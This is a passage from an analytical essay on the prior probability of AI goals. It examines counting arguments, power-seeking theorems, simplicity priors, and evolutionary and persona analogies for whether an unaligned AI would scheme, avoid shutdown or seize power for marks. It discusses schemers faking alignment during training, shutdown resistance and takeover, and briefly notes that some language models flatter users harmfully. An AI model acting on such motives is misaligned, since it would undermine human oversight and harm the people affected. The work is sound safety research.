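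Carlsmith defended a modest use of indifference with a murder case. If one of a town's thousand people is a murderer and there are no clues, it seems natural to give each resident a probability of about 1 in 1,000. Belrose answered that a detective has a reason to count people, because courts convict individuals, and that even then the detective would do better to use what is known about who commits murders. Possible goals have no comparable natural unit to count. Carlsmith's challenge still has some force, because someone with very little evidence needs a starting probability, and Belrose and Pope's essay doesn't offer a full alternative. An equal-weight figure is probably most useful as a check. If redrawing the list of goals changes the figure by ten bits, the forecaster should set it aside and think about what training would favour.

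### Whether friendly goals are rare on any count

In a May 2026 discussion on the forum LessWrong, a critic of counting arguments compared them to map projections. Greenland looks almost as big as Africa on a Mercator map because of how the map flattens the globe. Similarly, the share of "friendly" goals depends on how someone reduces complicated minds to a simple space of goals. The critic still saw some value in counting, and accepted that ignorance about AI goals is a reason to be uncertain about them.

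A defender replied that the choice of space hardly matters, because minds that value human happiness would take up only a tiny part of almost any space. The critic called this a counting argument about counting arguments, open to the same objection. The defender then gave the example of every possible setting of an enormous neural network's parameters at a fixed precision. Some settings would produce a superintelligence, the defender argued, but only a vanishingly small fraction of those would be friendly. A weighting of the settings that made friendly ones probable would have to include a lot of specific information.

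The critic found this a more reasonable place to start, but answered with an example from biology. Of all the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse, hardly any would produce one with legs, and most would produce blobs of brain tissue. Someone who only counted genomes would expect intelligent animals with legs to be extremely rare. Evolution produces them easily because legs are useful. Nobody knows how hard it would be to set up a training process that just as reliably produces AIs that spare humans.

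The example shows that a tiny share of the possibilities can still be the likely result when something selects for it. But natural selection acts directly on legs, because they affect how well an animal survives, while training acts on motives only through behaviour. The comparison therefore works well for motives that show up in how an AI behaves during training, but less well for the choice between an aligned AI and a competent schemer, where the result would depend on the inductive bias of the training process.

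Someone who refuses to count the possible goals still has a prior. The defender asked whether the critic would accept a bet that pays a billion dollars if superintelligence doesn't kill everyone and costs one cent if it does. Anyone who would accept some such bets and refuse others has at least a rough probability. The critic agreed, but wouldn't treat deep ignorance as a probability of 50%.

The defender's own estimate shows that the count may have little effect on the final probability. The defender started with astronomically small odds that a random superintelligent network would be friendly, adjusted for training on human text and for further training, and ended at "maybe 50%". The defender agreed that the estimate depends almost entirely on how the details of training change the starting figure.

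### Behaviour that many goals have in common

Some claims don't require a forecaster to pick out the right goal, because they add up the probabilities of many goals:

P(behaviour) = sum over all goals of P(goal) × P(behaviour, given that goal).

Suppose, as an invented example, that an AI has one of 1,000 equally likely goals, and 700 of them would lead it to avoid being shut down. The probability that it avoids shutdown is then 70%, even though each goal has a probability of only 0.1%. If instead every goal gave at least a 60% chance of avoiding shutdown, the overall probability would be at least 60% no matter how likely each goal was.

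But if some goals don't lead to the behaviour, the probability of each goal matters again. Suppose 999 goals would lead an AI to avoid shutdown and one wouldn't, but training is 90% likely to produce that one. The probability of avoiding shutdown is then only 10%. This is true even if we know that the AI is unaligned. An AI whose goal is a slightly distorted version of its instructions might still let people switch it off, and training might produce such goals much more often than their share of a list of possible goals would suggest.

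One such claim is Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis, which holds that many final goals lead to the same instrumental goals. He lists self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, improving one's own thinking, developing better technology, and acquiring more resources.

### The theorem about "most" reward functions

In *Optimal policies tend to seek power*, Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to formalize part of this idea mathematically. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) explains their theorem in detail and disputes what people infer from it.

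The theorem is about an agent that moves between a finite number of states and gets a reward in each. A reward function is the list of those rewards. A discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. Turner and colleagues define the agent's power in a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × the expected value of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Here V*(s) is the total discounted reward the agent would get by acting optimally from s onward. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for s itself, because power concerns the future. The expected value averages over the reward functions the agent might have. The factor in front keeps the result finite when the agent cares a great deal about the future.

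If one state offers copies of all the future paths that another does, and perhaps more, the theorem implies that it gives the agent at least as much power on "most" reward functions. A related result implies that moving toward the larger set of options tends to be the best choice if no other action leads to either set. A shutdown state leads only to itself, so it offers very few options.

"Most" here means that if any reward function's rewards are shuffled among the states in every possible way, at least as many of the shuffled versions favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. As a simplified example, suppose a patient agent can settle permanently in any one of five states, one of which is being switched off, and the five rewards are all different. There are 120 ways to assign the rewards. Being switched off gets the highest reward in 24 of them, so the agent would avoid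 it in the other 96, or 80%.

The 80% is a proportion of the shuffled reward functions, and it is a probability only if training is equally likely to produce each of them. Thorstad illustrates the problem with the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her. The man values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. Swapping the values would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he could easily have become one. If he could also blackmail or murder her, there would be 24 ways to assign four different values to his options, and he would commit a crime in 18 of them. Adding more crimes to the list increases that proportion without making him any more dangerous.

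Thorstad also replaces the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a network of states that the agent can never leave and where it only does harmless things like counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it has more options than the rest of the world, so most shuffled reward functions favour going there. If the theorem is a good guide to behaviour, developers could make AIs safe by offering them a Dreamland. If a sensible agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states is a poor guide to behaviour, and the argument that agents will avoid shutdown loses its support. Dreamland splits one harmless outcome into many, just as a forecaster can split one row of the grader claim's rivals into a thousand.

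The theorem also isn't directly about harming people. Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents that care enough about the future would tend to gather resources at the expense of others. But they define power as just the ability to achieve one's goals, and an agent that wanted to save the whales would seek it too.

### What randomly chosen desires would lead to

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow tests Bostrom's thesis by asking what a rational superintelligent AI called Sia would choose if its desires were drawn at random. How much Sia likes each possible way the world could go is drawn independently, with the same expected value for each. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument, though he thinks it is fair to object that an AI is more likely to want to do the task it was trained for than any of the countless alternatives.

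Between any two options, Sia is equally likely to prefer either one. With three or more, some become more likely than others to be its favourite. If the draws follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), Sia is biased toward options that leave less to chance. The spread of the value that Sia might place on an option is proportional to

√(sum of P(W)² over all possible worlds W),

where P(W) is the probability of ending up in world W after choosing that option. This is 1 for an option that certainly leads to one world, and 1/2 for an option that is equally likely to lead to any of four. An option that mixes four worlds averages Sia's feelings about them, so it is less likely to come out as the best or the worst. In one of Gallow's illustrations, with three options, the probabilities of Sia choosing each are about 38%, 33% and 29%.

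In many simple decisions, Sia is also more likely to keep its desires than to change them. Suppose it can either keep them and later choose between A and B, or change them in a way that will make it choose A. If each of the three possible outcomes is equally likely to be the one Sia most prefers, it will keep its desires two-thirds of the time, because keeping them lets it choose between two of the three.

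For the same reason, Sia tends to prefer choices that allow more choices later. If it sees ten prizes one at a time and must either take the current prize or wait for the next, there is a 90% chance that it likes one of the later prizes better than the first, so it will probably wait. This is close to the result of Turner and colleagues, but Gallow shows that this tendency isn't a bias toward staying alive. Suppose Sia can take a safe option that ends the game, or play Russian roulette and get the same choice again if it survives. A Sia with randomly chosen desires is more likely to play, because playing can lead to more choices.

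Gallow finds no general bias toward survival, resources, technology or self-improvement. Whether Sia seeks these depends on its situation and on what it wants. An AI whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would waste time by gathering resources. Killing off humanity might leave Sia with more choices, because it would remove a threat, or with fewer, because other agents create many of the decisions Sia faces.

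The biases he finds may be too small to make any particular act likely. Someone asked to pick a number between one and a billion is more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but still very unlikely to say either. A forecaster who reads that an AI would be "biased toward" something therefore needs to know how large the bias is.

These results assume that an AI's desires are drawn at random, and nobody trains an AI that way. They count against the idea that dangerous behaviour follows from intelligence and ignorance alone, but they don't show that a real AI would be safe. Training might produce desires more dangerous than random ones, such as a desire for resources for their own sake.

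### Useful, pursued, and pursued to catastrophe

Thorstad divides instrumental convergence into three claims of increasing strength. Goal Realization is the claim that certain things, such as power, would help agents achieve a wide range of goals. Goal Pursuit is the claim that many intelligent agents would likely pursue those things. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit is the claim that they would likely pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

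Proponents of convergence often establish the claim about usefulness and then assume the others. Thorstad says that money would help with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. Gallow says that being a billionaire would be useful to him, but he isn't likely to try to become one because he would rather have the time it would take. An AI might decline to seek power for either reason.

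A common reply is that acquiring power would have few drawbacks for a superintelligence. Gallow answers that a drawback is something an agent doesn't want, so this reply depends on an assumption about the AI's desires, which the forecaster doesn't know. Gallow's answer seems only partly right. Greater ability reduces the time, effort and risk that a plan involves, whatever the agent wants, but an agent that dislikes what the plan does to people would still have that reason to avoid it.

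Thorstad thinks that an argument for catastrophe would have to show that AIs will be severely misaligned. An AI that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but harmless. A dangerous AI would care far too little about humans losing control, or care so much about something else that it outweighed their loss. He doubts that faulty training would produce such severe misalignment in systems that understand morality well. When he told GPT-4o to suppose that it was a superintelligence with the sole aim of curing cancer as fast as possible, it refused to consider infecting everyone with tumours to speed up its research.

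That is weak evidence, because a schemer would give the same answer. Thorstad's criticism of the arguments for catastrophe is more persuasive than his reasons for expecting systems to turn out well. Showing that an argument doesn't establish a claim removes a reason to believe the claim, but doesn't make it improbable.

A forecaster who wants to go from "power is useful for most goals" to "an unaligned AI would probably seize power" still has to show that the AI would pursue its goals consistently enough for the usefulness of power to affect what it does. The forecaster also has to show that training tends to produce goals that power would serve, which can't be established by counting possible goals. Finally, the AI must expect to gain more than it loses by seizing power, and it must not care about anything else enough to hold back.

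Instrumental convergence supports only the part of the grader claim about what the AI would do to get marks, and gives no reason to think the AI would want marks.

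## Favouring simpler goals

If training makes some goals more likely than others, a forecaster needs to know which ones. A common answer is that it favours simple goals. A simplicity prior gives more probability to hypotheses with shorter descriptions, and it can be defined exactly in mathematics. But the length of a description depends on the language used, so the choice of language can determine which goals the prior favours. Experiments on neural networks give some idea of which language is appropriate for them.

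### Weights from program length

Suppose we write a goal as a computer program that reads a description of the world and returns a number for how good that world is. The goal's Kolmogorov complexity, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that returns the same numbers. A simplicity prior gives the goal a weight of about 2^-K.

The formula comes from imagining that someone chooses each bit of a program by flipping a coin. The chance of getting a particular K-bit program is then 2^-K. Longer programs can produce the same goal, but together they raise its weight by at most a constant factor. In 1964, the mathematician Ray Solomonoff proposed a general method of prediction based on a similar idea.

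Suppose the shortest program for goal A is 200 bits long and the shortest for goal B is 210. Both weights are tiny, but their ratio is 2^10, so the prior favours A by 1,024 to 1. If A and B were the only possibilities, A would have a probability of about 99.9%, and it would take ten bits of evidence for B to make the odds even. Yet ten bits is a small difference in program length, slightly more than it takes to specify two letters of the alphabet.

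No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity (K) of every goal, so researchers estimate it, often by measuring how much a file can be compressed. They also need a measure of simplicity that doesn't depend on probability. Carlsmith warns that people sometimes call a hypothesis simple when they only mean that it has a high prior, which makes "simple hypotheses are more probable" true by definition.

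### Complete goals and claims about them

The formula applies to complete goals, each of which ranks every possible world. Most claims about motives would be true under many different goals. The probability of such a claim is the sum of those goals' weights and does not depend directly on the length of the sentence that states it.

A claim's length does not determine its probability. "The AI wants gold or silver or copper" is at least as probable as "the AI wants gold and silver and copper", though the two are about the same length. A very long claim can also be almost certain. For example, the claim that the AI does not have some extremely complicated goal has to describe the whole goal, but nearly all the probability is on other goals, which make the claim true.

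A claim can be short to state and still be extremely improbable. For example, "The AI has the alphabetically first goal whose shortest program is a million bits long" describes a single goal, and a prior that favours simpler goals gives it a weight of about 2^-1,000,000. The short description doesn't make the goal simpler, because no short program could work out which goal it describes.

Under a simplicity prior, a complicated kind of goal can also be as probable as a simple one if it comes in enough versions. In the example above, 1,024 goals as complex as B would together have the same weight as A. Each extra bit halves a program's weight but doubles the number of possible programs.

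The grader claim takes a long sentence to state, but that doesn't make its prior low. Its probability depends on the total weight of all the goals that would lead an unaligned AI to take control for the sake of marks. Each condition in the claim can only reduce that total, by an amount that depends on which goals it excludes.

### A language in which any goal is simple

Computer scientists measure program length on a universal machine, which is a computer that can imitate any other. Many machines are universal, and the choice between them can give any goal a prior probability close to 1.

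Let U be a standard universal machine and g any goal. We can build another machine, V, that works as follows:

- V reads its input one bit at a time. If any of the first n bits is a 1, it stops and outputs g.
- If the first n bits are all zeros, V passes the rest of the input to U and outputs whatever U outputs.

V is universal too, because it can do anything U can do once it has read n zeros. If the input consists of coin flips, the chance of n zeros in a row is 2^-n. V therefore outputs g with a probability of at least

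1 − 2^-n.

On V, the shortest program for g is one bit long. Every other goal needs n more bits than on U, so its weight is smaller by a factor of 2^n. The goal g then has 99.9% of the total weight when n = 10, and about 99.9999% when n = 20.

The same method works for any claim that some goals make true and others make false. A large enough n brings the probability of the claim as close to 1 as we like if g is one of the goals that make it true, and moves it toward 0 if g is not. So someone who knows only that training favours simple goals can't put any limit on the probability of the grader claim.

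This may seem to contradict the invariance theorem, a standard result that people often cite to show that the choice of machine hardly matters. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every x.

The constant c is roughly the length of the program that one machine needs to simulate the other. To simulate V, U needs a program that contains g, so c is large if g is complex on U. The theorem still holds, but a difference of c bits in length can change the probability by a factor of 2^c.

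Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains when the constant is harmless. For any two fixed machines, the difference between the two complexities becomes negligible relative to the length of the data as the sequence grows. But if the sequence is fixed first, we can choose machines that make the difference as large as we like. A forecaster comparing a few possible goals is in the second situation.

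A poor choice of machine also matters less when there is plenty of data. Sterkenburg shows that if someone predicts by averaging many methods and gives one of them a starting weight of w, their total loss will exceed that method's by at most −log₂ w bits. An extra loss of 100 bits hardly matters over a billion predictions. But if developers have only a few bits of evidence about an AI's motive, a 100-bit difference in the prior would outweigh it.

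Calling one machine simpler than another requires a language for describing machines, and choosing that language raises the same problem again. We therefore can't settle the matter by rejecting V as contrived, because it has g built into it, and using a natural machine instead. Sterkenburg adds that an argument for one particular machine closely resembles an argument for a particular inductive bias. That seems the right way to approach the question for an AI's goals, where the relevant language is the one that best describes what training makes easy to learn.

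### Catastrophic goals that pass a strict test

Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* after proving that a very good approximation to human values can still be disastrous.

In the model, researchers train a powerful agent and deploy it if its values are close enough to human ones. People give each state x in a set X of possible world states a value f(x), and the agent gives it a value g(x), both between 0 and 1. The agent makes the states it values highly more probable. As its power grows without limit, almost all the probability goes to the states it values most. Its values are catastrophic if this always drives the expected human value down to the lowest possible level.

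In the simplest version, X is finite and training guarantees that f and g differ on no more than a share β of the states. Suppose people value some states more than others but consider none of them perfect, so f is always below 1. Cross and colleagues prove that a catastrophic g can then pass the test if and only if

β ≥ 1/|X|,

where |X| is the number of states. To construct one, they take the state people like least, have the agent value it at 1, and leave everything else unchanged. The agent now disagrees with people about a single state, but that state is its favourite. If β is less than 1/|X|, the test doesn't allow even one disagreement, so the agent's values must be exactly human.

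The test can be a little looser if people consider some states perfect, because a catastrophic agent must also be wrong about all of them. With m perfect states and at least three different values in use, the threshold rises to (m + 1)/|X|.

In the paper's example, an agent controls two switches at a railway junction as two trains approach. Both trains should go straight on. If one turns, it loses time, and if both turn, they crash.

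| Trains | Human value | Agent's value |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Both go straight | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Only train 2 turns | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Only train 1 turns | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Both turn and crash | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The agent is right about three of the four states, so it passes any test that allows errors on a quarter of them. With ten switches there would be 1,024 states, and a test would have to allow no errors at all.

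When the states form a continuous range, no test of this kind is strict enough, because the agent's values can always have a spike at the worst state that is too narrow for the test to detect. In another version, the agent cares about everything people care about but trades these things off differently. A restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction might give up satisfaction completely to serve more meals.

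Cross and colleagues point out that they have proved only that catastrophic values can pass, not that training is likely to produce them. They don't consider the spike a natural thing for an agent to learn, and they expect most natural approximations that pass a strict test to be well aligned. To estimate the probability of catastrophe, they would need a prior over the agent's values. They think a simplicity prior would be a natural choice, but it could give almost any answer, depending on which universal machine is used to define it.

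In the railway example, a program for the catastrophic values on an ordinary machine could be the program for human values plus a short instruction to move the worst state to the top. If that instruction took 30 bits (an invented figure) and no shorter program existed, the catastrophic values would have about a billionth of the weight of the human ones. But the catastrophic values would be almost certain on a machine built to favour them.

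### Measured simplicity bias

Researchers can measure which functions are simple for a neural network by setting its parameters at random many times and recording what it computes each time. The random parameters take the place of the random program.

This work grew out of a more general result. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, argued that many systems that turn inputs into outputs mostly produce simple outputs when the inputs are random. They derived an upper limit on the probability of an output x,

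P(x) ≲ 2^(−aK̃(x) − b),

where K̃(x) is an estimate of the output's complexity, and a and b are constants that depend on the system. Dingle, Valle Pérez and Louis (2020), in *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs*, refined the limit by including the complexity of the inputs. They tested it on the folding of RNA, on a simple machine that converts one string into another, and on a perceptron, which is a very basic neural network.

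An upper limit that keeps complex outputs rare still allows some simple outputs to be rare too. *Low complexity, low probability patterns and consequences for algorithmic probability applications* (2022) tested how well complexity predicts which of two outputs is more probable. The predictions were often more accurate than the 50% expected from guessing, but well below 100%. So even with a strong overall bias toward simplicity, the simpler of two goals may not be the more likely one.

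Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, studied networks that take seven yes-or-no inputs and give one yes-or-no answer. There are 128 possible combinations of inputs, so there are 2^128 possible functions, or about 3 × 10^38. They drew 100 million random parameter settings and used a compression method to estimate the complexity of each resulting function. A function's probability roughly halved with each extra bit of complexity, much as in a simplicity prior.

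The researchers also weakened this bias towards simple functions, by drawing the starting parameters from a wider range, to see whether the networks learned less well. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit any such training set, and choosing one at random did no better than guessing. The strongly biased networks did much better than the weakly biased ones when the correct function was simple, but both did badly when it was very complex.

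Mingard and colleagues estimate that even in the weakly biased networks, the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But complex functions are so numerous that these networks still usually produced one. In the strongly biased networks, the lower probability of each complex function roughly cancelled out the larger number of them. A modest change in the strength of the bias can therefore change the kind of function that training finds.

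The same pattern appeared when the researchers trained larger networks to classify handwritten digits and small photographs. Networks with a weaker bias towards simplicity did worse on new images, and the gap narrowed when the researchers made the task more complex by scrambling some labels. These networks were too big for the full calculation, so the evidence that simplicity explains the result is less direct.

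*Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity* (Musat, 2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect some bias of this kind. Developers often use weight decay, which pushes a network's parameters toward zero during training. For networks that run the same layer repeatedly and store their parameters with fixed precision, Musat proves that the smallest total parameter size needed to compute a function f grows in proportion to K(f) / log₂ K(f), where K(f) is the Kolmogorov complexity of f. But training may not find the network that achieves this minimum. Musat's preliminary work also suggests that the usual ways of choosing parameters at random would not reproduce Solomonoff's prior.

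These results don't identify a single language that all training uses. Sterkenburg finds it interesting that some networks behave as though they had a prior based on a common compression method, but sees no good reason to treat that method as a proxy for a universal standard of simplicity. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) notes that no proof connects the simplicity of an individual model to its success on new data. It also cites work suggesting that a popular type of network has a bias that suits images but not tables of data.

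Applying the results to motives takes a further step, since a network that classifies digits has no goals. Mingard and colleagues measured the complexity of a network's whole input-output behaviour, which may differ greatly from the complexity of a goal inside a planning system. A simple goal can lead to very complicated behaviour, as it does in chess. Mingard and colleagues also think much of the recent progress in large models probably depends on biases from the training method, in addition to the one they measured.

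A bias toward simplicity can still produce a complicated result. As Mingard and colleagues gave neural networks more training examples, the networks learned functions closer in complexity to the correct one. An AI trained on an enormous amount of human text and feedback might end up with very complicated goals if no simpler ones fit that training as well.

### The case that simplicity favours scheming

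In Carlsmith's account, Hubinger divides an AI into a model of the world, a method of planning and a goal. He assumes that the first two are equally complex in every candidate, so only the goals differ in complexity. An aligned AI or a reward-seeker needs one particular goal, but many goals would make an AI a schemer, so training can select the simplest of these.

Carlsmith thinks the best reason to expect training to favour simplicity is that a simpler AI leaves more parameters free for other uses, which should help it score well. He doubts that a simpler goal would free many parameters. A trillion-parameter model probably represents at least 10,000 concepts as complex as honesty. If those take up at most 1% of its parameters, each needs no more than about a million, or a millionth of the model.

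Having a simpler goal would save a schemer few parameters, because it still has to understand honesty in order to fake it. The AI only needs a way to mark one of its existing concepts as its goal. Carlsmith supposes that the AI has 2^50 concepts, about a quadrillion, and gives each one a 50-bit label. If each bit takes one parameter, a schemer with the simplest possible goal would save at most about 50 parameters out of a trillion.

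Whether 50 bits is a lot depends on why simplicity matters. If it matters because simpler goals free up parameters, saving 50 out of a trillion is negligible. If training chooses goals with probabilities proportional to 2^-K, a 50-bit advantage means odds of about a quadrillion to one. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training works this way. The experiments of Mingard and colleagues found a similar pattern for whole functions in small networks, but nobody has tested for it in the choice between concepts that a large model already has.

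If training very strongly favoured simple goals, and wanting as much hydrogen as possible happened to be the simplest long-term goal, we should expect an AI trained to collect gold coins to become a schemer that wants hydrogen. Carlsmith is sceptical of predictions like this. He adds that such training would keep simplifying a schemer's goal even after the AI had begun to scheme. An AI that knew this would have less reason to behave well in training, since doing so wouldn't protect its goal.

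Simplicity might favour reward-seeking over following a written specification. A specification can run to many pages, while "get high marks" is a single idea that the AI has to understand anyway. But once the AI has read the specification, "do what the specification says" may also be a single idea. A long specification needn't produce a complex goal if the goal only has to refer to a concept the AI already has.

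For the grader claim, it also matters whether an AI would more easily learn to want marks on the current task or marks for all time. Limiting the goal to the current task takes extra words in English, but the limited goal might be simpler for an AI trained on separate tasks, each with its own mark.

### The case that simplicity favours the intended goal

One reply to the hydrogen example is that concepts an AI often uses in training may be easier to turn into goals. People find "threat" a simpler idea than "hydrogen", for instance, probably because threats mattered more in human evolution. But as Carlsmith points out, this also favours the intended goal and reward, since both are especially prominent in training. A schemer's goal could still be simpler, but the wide range of goals a schemer could have would give it less of an advantage.

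A schemer also has to reason from its long-term goal to the value of scoring well, and to watch for a chance to stop cooperating. This takes time and may take additional parameters, so the assumption that only the goal differs in complexity could be wrong. Carlsmith guesses that the disadvantage of this extra reasoning substantially outweighs the advantage of a simpler goal. Developers could increase that disadvantage by giving the AI less time to think.

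A preference for simplicity also might not extend to goals. A bias toward simple explanations helps a network predict the world if the patterns in the world are simple. But unless there is an objective morality, there is no correct goal for the AI to discover, so a simpler goal isn't more accurate. Training might still favour simple goals as a side effect, much as a person might prefer a simple moral theory without thinking it was objectively true.

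Carlsmith concludes that schemers probably can have simpler goals, other things being equal, but that the difference may be very small. He gives the simplicity argument little weight beyond what he already gives the hazy counting argument. That seems reasonable while nobody knows how many bits simpler schemers' goals would be, or how much each bit affects what training produces.

### The grader claim in two languages

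Suppose a forecaster considers only three motives for an unaligned AI: marks, resources, and a distorted version of its instructions. One language has short labels for concepts common in ordinary text, and the other has them for concepts that came up often in training. The bit counts (K) in this table are invented, and each motive's share is its weight, 2^-K, divided by the total for the three.

| Motive | Bits, ordinary text | Share | Bits, training | Share |
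| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Marks | 9 | 11% | 5 | 62% |
| Distorted instructions | 10 | 5% | 6 | 31% |
| Resources | 6 | 84% | 8 | 8% |

The share for marks rises from 11% to 62%, although no label changes by more than four bits. The forecaster may have good reasons to prefer the second language, because training gives the AI its goals. But those reasons concern how training works and can't be derived from the formula. In either language, the probability of the grader claim is lower than the share for marks, because wanting marks is only one of the claim's assumptions.

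## Taking base rates from humans, animals and existing AI

Another way to set a prior is to count how often existing minds have had a certain kind of motive. That frequency is a base rate, and the minds it comes from are the reference class. A base rate at least starts from things that happened, whereas the results of counting goals or measuring their simplicity depend heavily on how someone describes the goals. But nobody has a record of past superintelligences, so forecasters have to use a rate from something similar, and they disagree about what is similar.

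### The reference class problem

Every case belongs to many classes, which have different base rates. An 80-year-old American alive in 2000 belonged both to the class of all Americans and to the class of Americans aged 75 or over, who were about nine times as likely to die that year as Americans overall. The narrower class is better here because age affects the risk of death and the class still has millions of members. Adding more of the person's characteristics would make the class resemble them more closely, but would eventually leave nobody to count. No general rule determines where to stop narrowing, and this is known as the reference class problem.

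This problem is severe for AI motives because even the broad classes contain few cases. A future AI will be the product of an optimisation process, like a human, and deliberately shaped by people, like a dog. It will probably also have learned from human writing, like today's language models. A commenter on the *IABIED Book Review*, which summarises the debate over Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), complained that the reviewer had merely picked an analogy and labelled it "the outside view", meaning a judgment based on the record of similar cases. The complaint applies to most base rates for AI motives, but they are still worth examining because an analogy can be informative if it resembles AI training in the way that matters.

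### Evolution

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that building superintelligence would almost certainly cause human extinction, and they use evolution as one of their main analogies. Natural selection favoured genes that were more likely to be passed on, but humans did not come to value passing on their genes for its own sake. They use contraception and eat sucralose, which tastes sweet but has no calories.

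*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, on the book's website, explains that our ancestors had to eat long before they could understand nutrition, so it was easier for evolution to make sugar taste good than to make them care about health. Squirrels likewise hoard nuts by instinct, probably without knowing that the nuts will get them through the winter. Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent also instills whatever drives are easiest to produce and improve the score soonest. They suspect this is why some language models flatter users even when it harms them.

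Humans are the only species able to understand what selection favoured in them, and they want other things, which suggests a base rate of one case out of one.

Critics say that evolution is too different from AI training to supply a base rate. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, point out that natural selection can act only on the genome, which holds very little information compared with a brain and none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter of a network directly. Carlsmith adds that selection could not have made our ancestors want genetic fitness, because they had no such concept, whereas a language model learns early in training what honesty and helpfulness are. *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* disputes the premise that evolution optimised humans for fitness,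 and its alternative title proposes that evolution is evidence for "robust rather than fragile" generalisation.

AI training still somewhat resembles evolution. The *IABIED Book Review* notes that developers often fit a reward model to people's preferences and then train the AI to satisfy it. Evolution similarly gave people a set of pleasures and pains, which then shape what each person learns. Yudkowsky and Soares say that their point doesn't depend on the details of biology, because any method of growing a mind is likely to run into some complications. That makes their argument harder to refute, but it also means that most of its support has to come from evidence about AI training.

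If high marks in training correspond to genetic fitness, humans are an example of minds that did not want what they were selected for. The analogy therefore supports the claim that the AI will be unaligned, but counts against the grader claim that it will want high marks.

### Selective breeding

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano calls natural selection a relatively weak analogy for AI training, because people can deliberately shape the training, and he prefers the analogy of animal breeding. If people were bred for friendliness and willingness to accept correction, he thinks they would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human ability. If the smartest of the friendly people kept running the programme carefully, it might not break down until abilities were far beyond that range.

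Dogs are the usual example. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient descent* says that dogs have smaller adrenal glands and lower baseline levels of the stress hormone cortisol than wolves, and that many breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted. The breeds that do attack are mostly ones people bred for aggression. A Macmillan psychology textbook describes a more controlled case, in which Belyaev and Trut bred foxes for tameness over many generations.

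So the rate of success looks high, at least for tameness in ordinary conditions. But a list of domesticated animals leaves out the species that people tried and failed to tame. Breeders also get traits they didn't select for, such as the breathing problems of flat-faced dogs. More seriously, no dog has ever had the chance to take control from its owner. The essay on breeding describes hypothetical superintelligent dogs that love people but replace them with even better owners.

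Training is in some ways more powerful than breeding. A breeder has to wait for a useful variation to appear, while gradient descent can correct a network after every batch of examples. A network can also represent ideas that no one could breed into a genome. Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour sometimes changes its conduct in general, an effect with no obvious parallel in animals.

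### Human lifetimes

Quintin Pope argues in *Evolution is a bad analogy for AGI*, which the *IABIED Book Review* quotes, that how individual people acquire their values is a closer reference class than evolution. A brain changes its connections as a person learns, much as training changes a network's parameters.

Few people are obsessed with their own reinforcement, as Kokotajlo noted, so using humans as the reference class gives a low rate for reward-seeking. It also gives a rate for kindness, which matters for whether an unaligned AI would spare humans. The sample includes billions of people, but they all have roughly the same inherited reward system. They tell us a lot about what that system produces and much less about what a different one would produce. For that second question, humanity may be closer to one case than to eight billion. AI developers can also choose what to reward, which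 a growing child's brain can't do.

### Characters in the training text

An AI might also resemble people because it learned from their writing. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) proposes that a language model learns to simulate many characters in its initial training on text, and that later training brings out and refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, talking to an AI assistant is something like talking to a character in a story. Anthropic, where the idea was developed, says that human-like behaviour appears to be the default and that it wouldn't know how to train an assistant that wasn't human-like.

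*Story Imprinting* (2026) tested part of this idea by training models further on third-person stories about human characters. The characters' traits and behaviour could transfer to the Assistant, especially from characters it resembled, even though nothing in the stories directly indicated what sort of character the Assistant was. This is some evidence that an assistant can take on dispositions from fiction, although a trait that shows up in conversation need not be a final goal.

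If assistants inherit motives in this way, the forecaster still has to decide which characters to count, since text contains saints, murderers and fictional AIs that seize power. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that stay constant across everything one speaker writes. It describes the view that an assistant is assembled from fragments of many speakers, and warns that such an assistant may value things nobody intended. In that case, the proportion of people who are kind would be a poor estimate of the probability that the AI is kind.

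Yudkowsky and Soares argue that an AI trained on human text won't necessarily have human motives. In *Won't LLMs be like the humans in the data they're trained on?*, they imagine an actress who learns to predict every drunk in a bar. She doesn't get drunk, and her predictions would get worse if she did. People can predict someone's anger by putting themselves in that person's place because human brains work in much the same way, but a language model can't use this shortcut. On their book's website, Yudkowsky and Soares accept that training on human data makes an AI more likely to care about human concepts, but say this "doesn't help much" because caring about people in exactly the right way is still a narrow target.

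*The persona selection model* compares language models to actors or authors. Both sides can accept the comparison with acting, but they disagree about whether the model playing the character has goals of its own. If it has none, the character's motives determine what the AI does, and human characters are a useful reference class. If it has some, the character's motives might matter only until the model has a reason to stop playing the part.

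This class suggests a low base rate for the grader claim, since few people or fictional characters would overthrow a government to get better marks. But the claim is about an AI trained mainly by reinforcement learning, and long training of that kind could make the AI very different from any character in its training text.

### Language models already in use

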